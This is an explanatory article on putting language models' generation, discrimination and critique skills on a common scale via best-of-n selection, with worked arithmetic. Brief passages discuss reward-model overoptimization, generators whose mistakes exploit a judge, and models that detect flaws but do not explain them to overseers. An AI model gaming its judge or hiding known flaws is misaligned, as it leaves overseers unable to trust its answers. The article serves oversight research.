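# Measuring Generation, Discrimination and Critique Ability on a Common Scale

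## The three skills and why their raw scores cannot be compared

A language model can answer a question, judge whether an answer is good, and explain what is wrong with it. Researchers call these skills generation, discrimination and critique. How they relate matters for overseeing models on hard tasks, because one way to check a model's work is to have a model help. A model that recognises bad answers more reliably than it avoids them can filter its own output. If it can't explain what is wrong with those answers, it is much less useful to a human reviewer.

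In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to do all three on topic-based summarization, which means summarising one aspect of a passage. One passage is a story about a quiet king who gives nobody orders, does the work himself and takes the narrator adventuring. Its last line thanks "king Steve. Minecraft Steve.", which shows that the kingdom is inside a video game. The question is about the story's setting, and the answer describes a medieval kingdom with a good and active king but doesn't mention the game.

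Writing that answer is generation. Discrimination is judging whether the same answer contains any flaw, a yes/no label that Saunders and colleagues call critiqueability. Here the label is yes. The critique is "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." A second yes/no label, helpfulness, marks whether a critique points out a legitimate flaw, and this one does.

A model can notice a flaw without explaining it correctly. In another sample from the same paper, the model wrote "principals" where it meant "principles". Five different critiques sampled from the same model all identified the wrong word, but only three proposed the right correction. Of the other two, one proposed adding an "l" and the other an "a". Labelers accepted the first three critiques and rejected these two.

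### Why the percentages do not line up

Each skill is scored as a percentage of some kind, but subtracting one score from another is misleading because guessing earns more on some tasks than on others. A model that knows nothing will score about 0% if it has to name the capital of France, because it must produce one right string out of an enormous number of wrong ones. If it has to decide whether a proposed city is the capital of France, and half the proposals are true, it can score 50% by guessing. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) uses this pair of questions to introduce its study of how models learn facts. The study found that a model with too little exposure to a fact can verify it well above chance while its generation accuracy is near zero. Some of that difference reflects skill, but 50 points of it come from guessing.

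The floor also doesn't stay at 50%. A discriminator that always gives the more common label has an accuracy equal to that label's share of the data. In the summarization data of Saunders and colleagues, labelers found no flaw in under 15% of the weakest models' answers and in over 30% of the best models'. A discriminator that always responds "flawed" is therefore right about more than 85% of the weakest models' answers and less than 70% of the best models', so its accuracy drops by more than 15 points even though the discriminator is the same.

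A model can score points on a multiple-choice test by guessing, averaging 25% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with four options per question, and 10% on its ten-option successor, MMLU-Pro. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model trained to pick the right option without seeing the question scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro. The official chance level therefore understates what a model can score without seeing the question.

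The same paper has a case where similar percentages are misleading. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, a model scored about 52% when it wrote its own answers and about 50% when it had to accept the right option and reject every wrong one separately. But flipping a coin for each of four options would pass the second test one time in sixteen, while guessing would almost never pass the first. The two tests also often gave different results for the same problem, with an agreement of only 0.43 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

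Critiques are harder to score because they have no answer key. A person has to judge whether each critique is valid and how much it matters. The OpenAI labelers used four grades of severity, from "Minor" to "Critical", each meant to be about twice as severe as the one below. Chance performance is also hard to define. A stock complaint about missing detail might do quite well on summaries, since most leave something out. No critique of a flawless answer can be valid, so the share of helpful critiques also depends on the share of flawed answers. Counting helpful critiques also ignores severity, so pointing out the spelling of "principles" earns the same credit as pointing out the missing video game.

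Davidson and colleagues correct the verification score for guessing by subtracting what a judge would score by always choosing the more common label. If 90% of the candidates are true, a judge's raw score must exceed 0.9 before it gets any credit. The correction gives generation and verification the same minimum, but they still have different maximums. A perfect generator scores 1.0, while a perfect judge's corrected score is 0.5 when the labels are evenly split and 0.1 when they split 90 to 10. Subtracting the generation score from the corrected verification score would therefore give a negative gap for a model that was perfect at both.

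Subtracting a generator's accuracy from a judge's can mislead. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time, and a judge accepts 85% of the right answers and rejects 85% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is 85%, 5 points below the generator's. But if the judge filters 1,000 answers, it keeps 765 of the 900 right ones and 15 of the 100 wrong ones, so 98% of the answers it keeps are right. It cuts the error rate from 10% to about 2%, though it also discards 135 right answers. If the generator is right only 30% of the time, judging by coin flip scores 20 points higher than the generator, but filtering that way leaves accuracy at 30% on average.

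### The basic measures

Most of the vocabulary fits into one example. Take 100 answers from a model, 30 of them correct.

Generator accuracy, written *p*, is the probability that one sampled answer to a question is correct. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates *p* for each problem as the fraction of 64 sampled answers that are correct. The average *p* over the 100 answers here is 0.3.

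Suppose a judge accepts 27 of the 30 correct answers and rejects 42 of the 70 incorrect ones. Its true positive rate, the share of correct answers it accepts, is 90%, and its true negative rate, the share of incorrect answers it rejects, is 60%. Its accuracy is 69%, one point below that of a judge that rejects everything. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the two rates, corrects this, giving the first judge 75% and the one that rejects everything 50%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing between judges because it does not depend on how common each label is. "Positive" means a correct answer here, whereas the 2022 discriminators output "yes" for a flawed one.

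Pairwise accuracy, written *a*, is the probability that a judge shown one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question prefers the correct one, with ties counting half. The judge doesn't have to accept or reject either answer. Random guessing scores 50% regardless of how strong the generator is, because every pair contains one answer of each kind.

An oracle is a source of correct judgements: an answer key, a program, or (by assumption) a human rater. Best-of-*n* means sampling *n* answers to one question, keeping the one a judge scores highest, and measuring the quality of the kept answer. If the judge is an oracle, the kept answer is correct whenever any of the samples is. The probability that at least one of *k* samples is correct has its own name, pass@*k*. For independent samples on a question with generator accuracy *p*,

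pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

so two samples at *p* = 0.3 give 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. No judge choosing between those two samples can do better than that.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports three results in the same unit, the percentage of 164 programming problems solved. The model Codex-S solved 37.7% with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem and the unit tests as an oracle to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When the program was instead chosen by the highest average log-probability per token under the model itself, without access to the tests, it solved 44.5%. This last rule is a weak judge, since it gained only 6.8 of the 39.8 percentage points between the single-sample and oracle results.

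An XY gap, finally, is the amount by which skill Y exceeds skill X on a common scale:

- GD gap = D − G
- GC gap = C − G
- CD gap = D − C

Each gap is the second letter's score minus the first's, so a positive CD gap means that discrimination beats critique. The GD gap therefore equals the GC gap plus the CD gap. The sum is meaningful only when G, D and C are in the same unit.

### What each gap is for

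Saunders and colleagues credit Alex Gray with coining "generator-discriminator gap", and their paper adds critique to generation and discrimination. Many later papers use the term "generation–verification gap" instead, but they do not all use it for the same quantity. Each gap is meant to help an overseer answer a practical question.

The GD gap measures whether a model can distinguish its own poor answers from its good ones. If the gap is positive, the overseer can get better answers from the same model by sampling several and using the discriminator to choose among them.

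The GC gap concerns whether showing people the model's critiques would help improve or check its answers. Saunders and colleagues worry about a negative gap, where a model can produce some good answers but cannot always explain why a worse one is worse. Training on critiques then does not steer the model away from the worse answers, and optimizing hard for that signal produces answers that only look good to people.

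The CD gap concerns whether a model can explain the flaws it detects. OpenAI's short research summary *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) discusses this under the heading "Do models tell us everything they know?" and relates it to supervising models that might mislead people or hide information. Convincing critiques of sound answers also contribute to the gap, because they lead people to reject good work, which lowers the model's critique performance.

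Saunders and colleagues argue for critiques, rather than training on a discriminator's score alone, partly because nobody may have the labels to train a good discriminator on hard tasks. They imagine a common security vulnerability that no human has discovered. Labelers would mark the vulnerable code as safe, and a discriminator trained on their labels would learn to do the same. A critique that named the vulnerability would at least give a person something to check.

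The paper also gives an informal intuition for what gaps to expect. For many tasks G should be at most D, since writing a good answer is usually harder than telling that an answer is wrong. How much harder depends on the problem. A hash function turns an input into a short code, called a hash, by a fixed procedure. Checking someone's hash takes the same work as computing it, so there may be no gap. Finding an input that produces a given hash is extremely hard, but checking a proposed input takes only one hash computation, so the gap may be large.

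C should also be at most D, because recognition can depend on cues that are hard to put into words. People tell cats from dogs at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular photo shows a cat and not a dog. Saunders and colleagues are unsure whether the gap between C and D closes completely even for something as explicit as a mathematical proof.

The direction of the GC gap is unclear because either generation or critique can be ahead, depending on the task. Someone may know how to smile for a camera but be unable to say why another smile looks fake, so their generation is ahead. But criticising a weak story plot is easier than writing a good story.

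Recent evidence mostly agrees with the first expectation, at least for questions of fact. Davidson and colleagues trained models from four families, at two sizes each, on invented facts, and the models consistently learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, includes a multiple-choice test that offered models their own wrong answers as options. The reasoning models tested avoided those answers and chose correctly 71% to 84% of the time, which the paper contrasts with work from around 2024 that had found generation to be ahead of understanding. The test somewhat favors discrimination, because it uses only questions on which the model's free answer had already scored badly, and a second free attempt would sometimes have been right. The 71% to 84% range also doesn't show how far discrimination exceeds generation,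 because there is no generation score on the same scale.

A common scale has to start at the same point for all three skills and must not shift when the share of flawed answers changes. The Codex figures suggest scoring a judge by the quality of the answers it selects. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) does this for creative writing, defining its gap as the average quality of the response a model picks from *N* of its own, minus the average quality of a single response. This covers generation and discrimination, but a critique doesn't select an answer until someone decides how bad the flaw it names is. The design question is what quantity all three skills can be converted into, and how to convert a critique into it.

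## The best-of-n definitions and their arithmetic

Saunders and colleagues convert everything into the quality of an answer by using both the discriminator and the critiques as judges in best-of-*n*. The three procedures are:

- Generation (G): sample one answer per question and rate it. G is the average rating.
- Discrimination (D): sample *n* answers per question, run the discriminator on each, and keep the answer with the lowest predicted probability of a flaw. D is the average rating of the kept answers.
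- Critique (C): sample *n* answers per question, have the model critique each one, and have a human or an oracle judge how severe each critique is. A critique that identifies no real flaw counts as least severe. Keep the answer with the least severe critique. C is the average rating of the kept answers.

Suppose the model writes a second summary of the Minecraft passage that mentions the video game but repeats itself. The discriminator might assign a 90% probability of a flaw to the first summary and 60% to the second, so the second is selected. For C, a labeler might grade the missing video game "Major" and the repetition "Minor", so the second is selected again. The probabilities and grades are used only to select a summary. The calculation then uses that summary's rating, which is on the same scale as the rating of any ordinary sample.

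A critique's severity is used only to rank the answers, so the critique doesn't need its own score in the final comparison. Saunders and colleagues say they chose this version of C because it was convenient to measure, and C gets some help that D doesn't, because a human checks each critique.

### Why not just use accuracy?

The paper gives two reasons, one of which is calibration. Computing a discriminator's accuracy requires a cut-off above which an answer counts as flawed, and a cut-off that suits a weak generator may not suit a strong one that makes fewer mistakes. Saunders and colleagues trained all their discriminators on the same dataset but used them on generators with very different rates of flawed answers. Best-of-*n* needs no cut-off. In the example above, a cut-off of 50% would reject both summaries, but the discriminator still ranked them correctly.

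The other reason is that best-of-*n* only compares answers to the same question. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, which the generator gets right 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it gets right 10% of the time. A judge accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one, without reading any of them. Its accuracy and balanced accuracy are both 90%, so correcting for the share of right answers doesn't reveal that it ignores the answers. But because it gives every answer to a given question the same score, it chooses among them at random, and its best-of-*n* accuracy is no higher than the generator's accuracy with a single answer.

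The definition of D also works for judges that never output a yes or no. A reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, gives each answer a number with no natural cut-off. Saunders and colleagues note that they could equally have used a reward model in place of their discriminator.

### Two answers, each right or wrong

Most of the paper's results use *n* = 2. Saunders and colleagues don't write out what the definitions imply when answers are simply right or wrong, but the derivation is short and explains a lot about how the gaps behave.

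Let *p* be the generator's accuracy on a question and *a* the judge's pairwise accuracy on it, and sample two answers independently. Both are right with probability *p*², and then the judge can't go wrong. Both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)², and then it can't go right. The remaining probability, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is for one right answer and one wrong one, and here the judge keeps the right one with probability *a*. Therefore

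D = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*

and subtracting G, which is *p*, gives

GD gap = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1)

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) depends only on the generator and is half the probability that exactly one of the two answers is correct. The factor 2*a* − 1 is the judge's pairwise accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1.

With *p* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.8, both answers are right 25% of the time and exactly one is right 50% of the time. The judge picks the right answer in 80% of those mixed pairs, which adds 40 percentage points. D is therefore 25% + 40% = 65%, G is 50%, and the gap is 15 percentage points.

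The same formula covers critiques, where *a* is now the probability that the severity ranking picks the right answer from a mixed pair. If *a* is 0.7, C is 0.60 and the GC gap is 0.10. The CD gap is the remaining 0.05. In general, the CD gap is 2*p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the two pairwise accuracies.

Under this formula, the gap can't exceed 0.25, because *p*(1 − *p*) is at most 0.25 and 2*a* − 1 is at most 1. The gap reaches 0.25 only when the judge is perfect and the generator is right exactly half the time. With a perfect judge and a generator that is right 90% of the time, the gap is only 0.09, because the two answers are usually both right.

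On a single question, the gap is negative only if *a* is below 0.5, which means the judge does worse than a coin flip. Saunders and colleagues make the same point about their gaps in general. They note that this could happen, for example, if the generator has already been optimized too hard against that judge, because its remaining mistakes would tend to be the ones the judge scores highly.

Over a whole test set, the gap is the average of *p*(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1) over the questions, so questions near *p* = 0.5 count for much more than very easy or very hard ones. The gap can therefore be negative even when the judge's average pairwise accuracy is above chance. Suppose one question has *p* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.4, and another has *p* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.8. The average accuracy is 0.6, but the gap is about −0.01. The "worse than chance" rule still holds if *a* is measured over the mixed pairs that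 sampling produces, most of which come from the first question in this example.

The spread of difficulty also matters when the judge is equally good on every question. In each row below, the generator's average accuracy is 50%.

| Accuracy on individual questions | GD gap, judge with *a* = 0.8 | GD gap, perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on all | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| 80% on half, 20% on half | 0.096 | 0.160 |
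| 90% on half, 10% on half | 0.054 | 0.090 |
| 100% on half, 0% on half | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, every question is either always or never answered correctly, so no pair contains both a correct and an incorrect answer, and the GD gap is exactly zero for any judge. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of a poor judge unless the measurement also includes how often the sampled answers differed in correctness.

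The same arithmetic works for summaries, which are rated on a scale rather than marked right or wrong. If two summaries are rated 6 and 4 out of 7, picking one at random gives 5 on average. Picking the better one gains a point over that and picking the worse one loses a point, so a judge that gets this pair right 80% of the time gains 0.6 of a point on average. In general, a judge that picks the better summary with probability *a* gains half the difference in ratings times 2*a* − 1. Mistakes on nearly equal summaries therefore barely reduce the gain, whereas plain pairwise accuracy counts them the same as mistakes on very unequal ones.

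### Win rates and their ceilings

People can compare each answer with a baseline answer instead of rating it on its own. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the selected answer wins, with ties counting half. Saunders and colleagues suggest using the generator's ordinary samples as the baseline. G is then 50% for every model by construction, which makes results from models of different sizes look more comparable.

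For right-or-wrong answers the conversion is simple. The selected answer scores 1 if it is right and the baseline is wrong, 0 if it is the other way round, and ½ if they match. Averaging those scores gives

win rate of X = (1 + accuracy of X − accuracy of G) / 2

where X can be D or C. In the running example, D's win rate is (1 + 0.65 − 0.50)/2 = 57.5%. The 15-point gap in accuracy has turned into a 7.5-point margin over 50%, so anyone comparing a win rate with an accuracy gap has to double the margin first.

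A win rate also has a maximum below 100%, which Saunders and colleagues give as 1 − 1/(2*n*), or 75% at *n* = 2. This assumes that the baseline is one of the *n* answers the judge chose from. If the judge is perfect and no two answers are equally good, the judge picks the baseline itself with probability 1/*n*, which is a tie and scores ½. Otherwise the judge's pick wins. The total is (*n* − 1)/*n* + 1/(2*n*), or 1 − 1/(2*n*).

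The ceiling is lower if the baseline is a fresh sample. The baseline is then one of *n* + 1 independent answers and is the best of them with probability 1/(*n* + 1), in which case even a perfect judge's pick loses. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the win rate in this setup cannot exceed *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 66.7% at *n* = 2. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that a perfect ranking reaches this limit when there are no ties.

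Right-or-wrong answers often tie, so their highest possible win rate is lower still. The accuracy gap at *n* = 2 can't exceed 0.25, which limits the win rate to (1 + 0.25)/2 = 62.5%. This limit is the same whether the baseline is a fresh sample or one of the two, because the conversion formula uses only the average accuracies.

| *n* | Baseline is one of the *n*, no ties | Fresh baseline, no ties | Right-or-wrong answers, *p* = 0.5 |
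|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 80.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 | 93.8% | 88.9% | 74.8% |
| very large | 100% | 100% | 75.0% |

The last column levels off because the baseline is right half the time, and then the selected answer can at best tie. Beirami and colleagues use this example, in which the selected answer's accuracy, 1 − 1/2^*n*, approaches 100% while its win rate approaches only 75%. In general, the win rate's limit is 1 − *p*/2, so on questions that the generator gets right 90% of the time, no judge can raise the win rate above 55%.

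These differences can change how a result should be interpreted. Suppose a paper reports a win rate of 65% at *n* = 2, and assume the judge errs equally often on close pairs and lopsided ones. If there were no ties, the judge's pairwise accuracy is 80% if the baseline was one of the two answers and 95% if the baseline was fresh. If the answers were only right or wrong, 65% is impossible as a true average, so the reader should suspect a mistake or sampling noise.

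### What a larger n adds and what it risks

Sampling more answers makes it more likely that a good judge has a correct one to choose. With a perfect judge, D equals pass@*n*, and the largest possible GD gap for right-or-wrong answers grows from 0.25 at *n* = 2 to 0.47 at *n* = 4 and 0.65 at *n* = 8. The gap also peaks on harder questions as *n* grows, moving from *p* = 0.5 to about 0.37 and then 0.26, so changing *n* changes which questions affect the measurement most.

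Pairwise accuracy is also no longer enough to determine the result. Suppose two judges each choose among answers from a generator with *p* = 0.5. The lenient judge accepts every right answer and 40% of wrong ones, while the strict judge accepts 60% of right answers and no wrong ones. Each picks at random among the answers it accepts, or among all of them if it accepts none. Both have a pairwise accuracy of 0.8, and both pick a right answer 65% of the time at *n* = 2. At *n* = 4, the lenient judge reaches 71% and the strict one 83%. At *n* = 8, the lenient judge is still at 71%, while the strict one reaches 96%.

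The lenient judge's success rate levels off because 29% of the answers it accepts are wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a general formula for judges that accept or reject, in which the success rate is the probability of accepting at least one answer times the share of accepted answers that are right. Drawing more answers pushes the first factor towards 1 but doesn't change the second.

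Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, extend this to judges that give scores. They prove that, for a single question, best-of-*n* accuracy depends only on the generator's accuracy and the judge's ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the cut-off moves. The area under that curve is the probability that a right answer outscores a wrong one (*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, 2026), so on one question it equals *a*. The judge affects best-of-2 accuracy only through this area. As *n* grows, accuracy depends increasingly on the strict end of the curve, where the cut-off accepts only the highest-scoring answers.

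So extrapolating from small *n* is unsafe. Dorner and colleagues show a grade-school maths question on which judges improved at the same rate at first and then diverged, and they prove that results at small *n* generally don't determine results at larger *n*. A best-of-2 gap therefore fairly summarizes how a judge handles typical pairs, but we can infer very little from it about the judge's highest scores.

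A worse possibility is that accuracy falls as *n* grows. Suppose that 2% of a generator's answers are wrong but get the judge's top score, and that the judge ranks all the others perfectly. With *p* = 0.5, the judge's pairwise accuracy is 96%. The accuracy of the selected answer is 0.98^*n* − 0.48^*n*, which is 73% at *n* = 2, 87% at *n* = 4, 85% at *n* = 8 and 27% at *n* = 64. The generator scores 50% without a judge. Accuracy falls because the judge always picks one of the top-scoring wrong answers when any are present, and a sample of 64 answers usually contains at least one, while a sample of two rarely does.

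Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in a setup where they could afford the labels. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement as the "gold" standard, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. When they selected answers by a smaller model's score, the gold score first rose with *n* and then fell. They fitted it with

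gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the reward model and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has shifted the distribution of answers from the generator's own. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

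A common formula for the KL divergence between best-of-*n* and the generator is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is an upper bound, and a close one when the generator rarely repeats an answer. Its square root, *d*, is about 0.44 at *n* = 2 and 2.4 at *n* = 1,000, so best-of-2 is a very weak test of a judge.

Ordinary random noise in the scores isn't enough to explain the fall. If a judge's score is the true quality plus such noise, picking the highest score partly selects for lucky noise, so the true quality rises by less than the score does, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues show this for normally distributed quality with independent noise that is either normal or bounded, and conclude that their falling curves need another explanation. Either the noise has a different shape or the judge fails systematically, as it does with the trick answers above.

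It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested how well deliberately faulty judges select robot actions. In one group of tasks, going from 30 candidate actions to 75 cut safe completions from 82% to 70% and raised safety violations from 10% to 18%. But that group was chosen because it showed the effect. Over all 60 cases, going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completions from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect judge. On average, then, the faulty judges lost about half of the possible gain, and adding candidates reduced safe completions in only some of the cases.

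Better judges help too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sampled 8,192 responses per prompt and trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold-score gain along each curve grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further improvement of the same size takes far more data than the last.

### Best-of-n as a preview of training

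Saunders and colleagues cared about selection for a practical reason. Best-of-*n* tests a training signal without training a model on it. If selecting the answers a judge prefers gives better answers, training the generator towards them may also help, but if it gives worse ones, training on that signal is a bad idea. The GD gap tests the discriminator's signal in this way, and the GC gap tests the signal from a human checking critiques.

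The idea appeared earlier in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which describes best-of-*n* as in effect "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training", where a policy is a model regarded as something that chooses outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on a reward model, is meant to produce a version of the generator's distribution in which high-reward answers are more likely. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-*n* produces a distribution of the same general form, and that for a given KL divergence its win rate is within one percentage point of the best achievable.

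Best-of-*n* predicts the results of reinforcement learning imperfectly, though. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. When they plotted gold score against the small reward model's score, the two methods looked more alike, but reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Another, more basic limit is that best-of-*n* uses only a reward model's ranking of answers, while RLHF training also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-*n*, yet can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one. If it gives nearly the same score to all of a model's usual answers, the model has little to learn from, even though the ranking is perfect.

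*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward models, found a similar split in practice. A reward model's score strongly predicted its performance in best-of-*n* sampling, but results in RLHF also depended on whether the reward model and the model being trained came from the same lineage. It is therefore reasonable to check that the gap is positive before training on a signal, and a negative gap is a good reason to stop. However, the size of the gap poorly predicts how much training will gain.

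### The generator's share of D

The main objection to these definitions is that D depends on the generator as well as on the judge's ability to discriminate. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the generator, so anything that makes its answers more alike shrinks the GD gap, even if the judge is no worse. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, can do this, and a generator that gives the same answer every time has a GD gap of zero.

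A GD gap of zero is correct here if an overseer wants to know how much selection will improve a model's answers, because there is nothing to choose between. But it may be badly wrong if the overseer wants to know whether the model can tell when its answers are bad. For example, a model might always give the same wrong answer to a question, and its discriminator might flag that answer every time. An overseer could use the flag to withhold the answer or send it to a person, but the GD gap would still be zero.

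Later work confirms that the generator's share is large. Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters under the same reward model, and the larger one gained less from selection. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), which combines many weak judges into one, reports that sampling more answers tends to help more than adding judges, provided the judges are combined well. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, finding that how far a selection method falls short of the best possible depends on both the generator's coverage and the judge's ROC curve.

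*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) treats the gain from verification as a property of the solver-judge pair. It tested all 144 pairings of 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as judges. In each pairing, the solver kept trying until the judge accepted an answer, up to ten times. The gain estimated from a single round of judging predicted the actual improvement well, and did so better for ten attempts than for three.

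Judges can be compared by running them all on the same sampled answers, so that any difference in D comes from the judging. This doesn't work for comparing how well models judge their own answers, because the answers then differ between models, and a stronger model will usually have a different *p* on every question.

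## Running the measurement: the 2022 experiment and its choices

Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose tasks first, because the tasks determine whether people or a program will check the answers and critiques for correctness. Saunders and colleagues used people to check one task and a program to check the other four.

The first is topic-based summarization. OpenAI's contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for over 2,000 passages from short stories, Wikipedia and the web. Each passage has one to eight questions. Usually one of them asks about a topic the passage doesn't cover, so the right summary is empty. Several questions can share a passage, which affects the error bars.

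The other four tasks are artificial, and hand-written programs check both the answers and the critiques.

| Task | Answer | Valid critique |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit, with its correct value |
| 3-SAT | True/false values that satisfy a logical formula | A clause that the values don't satisfy |
| Alphabetize | A list of words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order |
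| RACE | Answers to multiple-choice questions about a passage | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer |

In the paper's Addition example, the proposed answer to 505,579 + 900,050 is 1,505,629, and the critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which is satisfied if at least one of its three conditions holds. Finding values that satisfy every clause can be hard, but checking one named clause is trivial.

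Saunders and colleagues wanted tasks like these, on which a critique is easier to check than an answer. They also adjusted the difficulty, for example by changing the number of digits, until most models could do each task some of the time. Anyone replicating the experiment has to do the same, because the GD gap is close to zero for every judge when the generator is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

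### One model for all three skills

Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned each of five pre-trained models of different ability on all the summarization tasks together, so the same model answers, judges and critiques. If the discriminator and the critic were separate models, a positive CD gap might only mean that the discriminator was the better model. Because they share weights, the critic at least contains whatever the discriminator uses to recognise a flaw.

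Joint training doesn't give each skill the same amount of practice, though. The training data held about 86,000 yes/no labels for whether an answer had a flaw and about 34,000 critiques, but a written critique contains far more to learn from than a yes/no label. It's hard to tell which skill this favors, so anyone replicating the experiment should report the counts and, if possible, check whether the CD gap changes with them.

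The yes/no labels also came from the critiques that labelers wrote of each answer, rather than from a separate judgement. An answer without any critique counted as flawless, so if a labeler missed an answer's flaws, the discriminator was trained to treat it as flawless.

The experimenters calculated the discriminator's score by dividing the probability the model gave to "Yes" by the sum of the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The prompt for critiques already contained the "Yes", so the model had to critique even a perfect answer, as the procedure for C requires.

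The five models were pre-trained on different data, so their parameter counts are not a fair measure of size. The paper orders them by their loss after fine-tuning and uses "model scale" to mean this loss.

On the artificial tasks, each model first learned from 100,000 questions with correct answers. It then produced its own answers, which were used to make 100,000 yes/no examples, half of them with wrong answers, and 50,000 critiques of the wrong answers. So each model learned to judge its own mistakes, whereas all five summarization models learned from the same data. A trend across model sizes on Addition may therefore come partly from differences in the training data.

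The sampling temperature also differed between training and test. The answers in this second round were sampled at temperature 0, which always takes the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), while the gap measurement used temperature 1. The test answers therefore contained more random mistakes than the answers the discriminators were trained on, which may have lowered D.

### Three ways to score an answer

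Best-of-*n* converts judging ability into answer quality, so the experiment needed a way to measure quality. Saunders and colleagues used a rating from 1 to 7, the share of answers with no flaw, and the win rate against the generator's ordinary samples. On the artificial tasks, the share with no flaw is the accuracy.

Averaging ratings treats going from 1 to 2 as the same improvement as going from 6 to 7. It also hides differences between labelers. If a strict labeler rates the answers that the discriminator kept and a lenient one rates the ordinary samples, the GD gap looks smaller than it is. A replicator can avoid this by having the same person rate all the answers to a question.

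The share of flawless answers doesn't reflect how serious the flaws are. The summary that leaves out the video game and the one that misspells "principles" both count as flawed, so preferring the second doesn't raise the score. This matters a lot for summaries, because labelers found flaws in most of them. If flaws were equally common on every question, about half of the pairs from the best models and more than 70% of the pairs from the weakest would contain two flawed summaries. A judge's ability to tell a small flaw from a large one could not improve the score on those pairs.

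The win rate gives credit for picking the less bad of two flawed answers, but it doesn't measure how good the answers are. G is 50% whether the summaries are excellent or terrible. Labelers also marked some ties, which lowered the highest possible win rate to below 75%.

Comparisons are also noisy. Labelers agreed on about 75% of them. If two labelers err independently and equally often, this means each is right about 85% of the time. Labeler mistakes alone would then shrink a perfect judge's margin over 50% by about 30%.

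The measure can also favor one skill over another. The discriminator learned to predict whether an answer has any flaw, while the critique procedure ranks answers by how severe their flaws are. Ranking by severity matches ratings more directly, so it makes sense to report more than one measure, as the 2022 paper does.

### When labelers miss flaws

A separate experiment in the paper shows how unreliable the labels can be. Labelers wrote as many critiques as they could of summaries of longer passages, either alone or with the help of eight critiques from the best model. On model-written summaries, labelers working alone found something to criticise 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6. With the model's critiques, they found something 78% of the time and gave an average rating of 4.9, so the share of summaries that seemed flawless fell from 46% to 22%.

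Some of the extra critiques were probably wrong or petty. But Saunders and colleagues also had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw, and those writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. Assistance doesn't seem to have made labelers much more gullible. Labelers found the deliberate flaw only 45% of the time with assistance, compared with 27% without it.

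How much does this distort the gaps? Suppose the assisted labels are correct. The unassisted labelers then missed 24 of every 78 flawed summaries, or about 31%. If they miss flaws at random, whichever judge selected the summary, then

measured gap = (1 − *m* − *f*) × true gap

where *m* is the probability of missing the flaws in a flawed answer and *f* is the probability of objecting to a flawless one. With *m* = 0.31 and *f* = 0, a true gap of 10 points shows up as about 7. This applies to the GD, GC and CD gaps alike, so random errors shrink them all without changing which skill comes out ahead.

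Saunders and colleagues point out that systematic errors are much worse. Suppose labelers always notice wrong names but never notice wrong dates. A discriminator trained on their labels will learn to rank a summary with a wrong date above one with a wrong name. The same labelers then rate that summary as flawless, so D goes up even though the summaries are no better.

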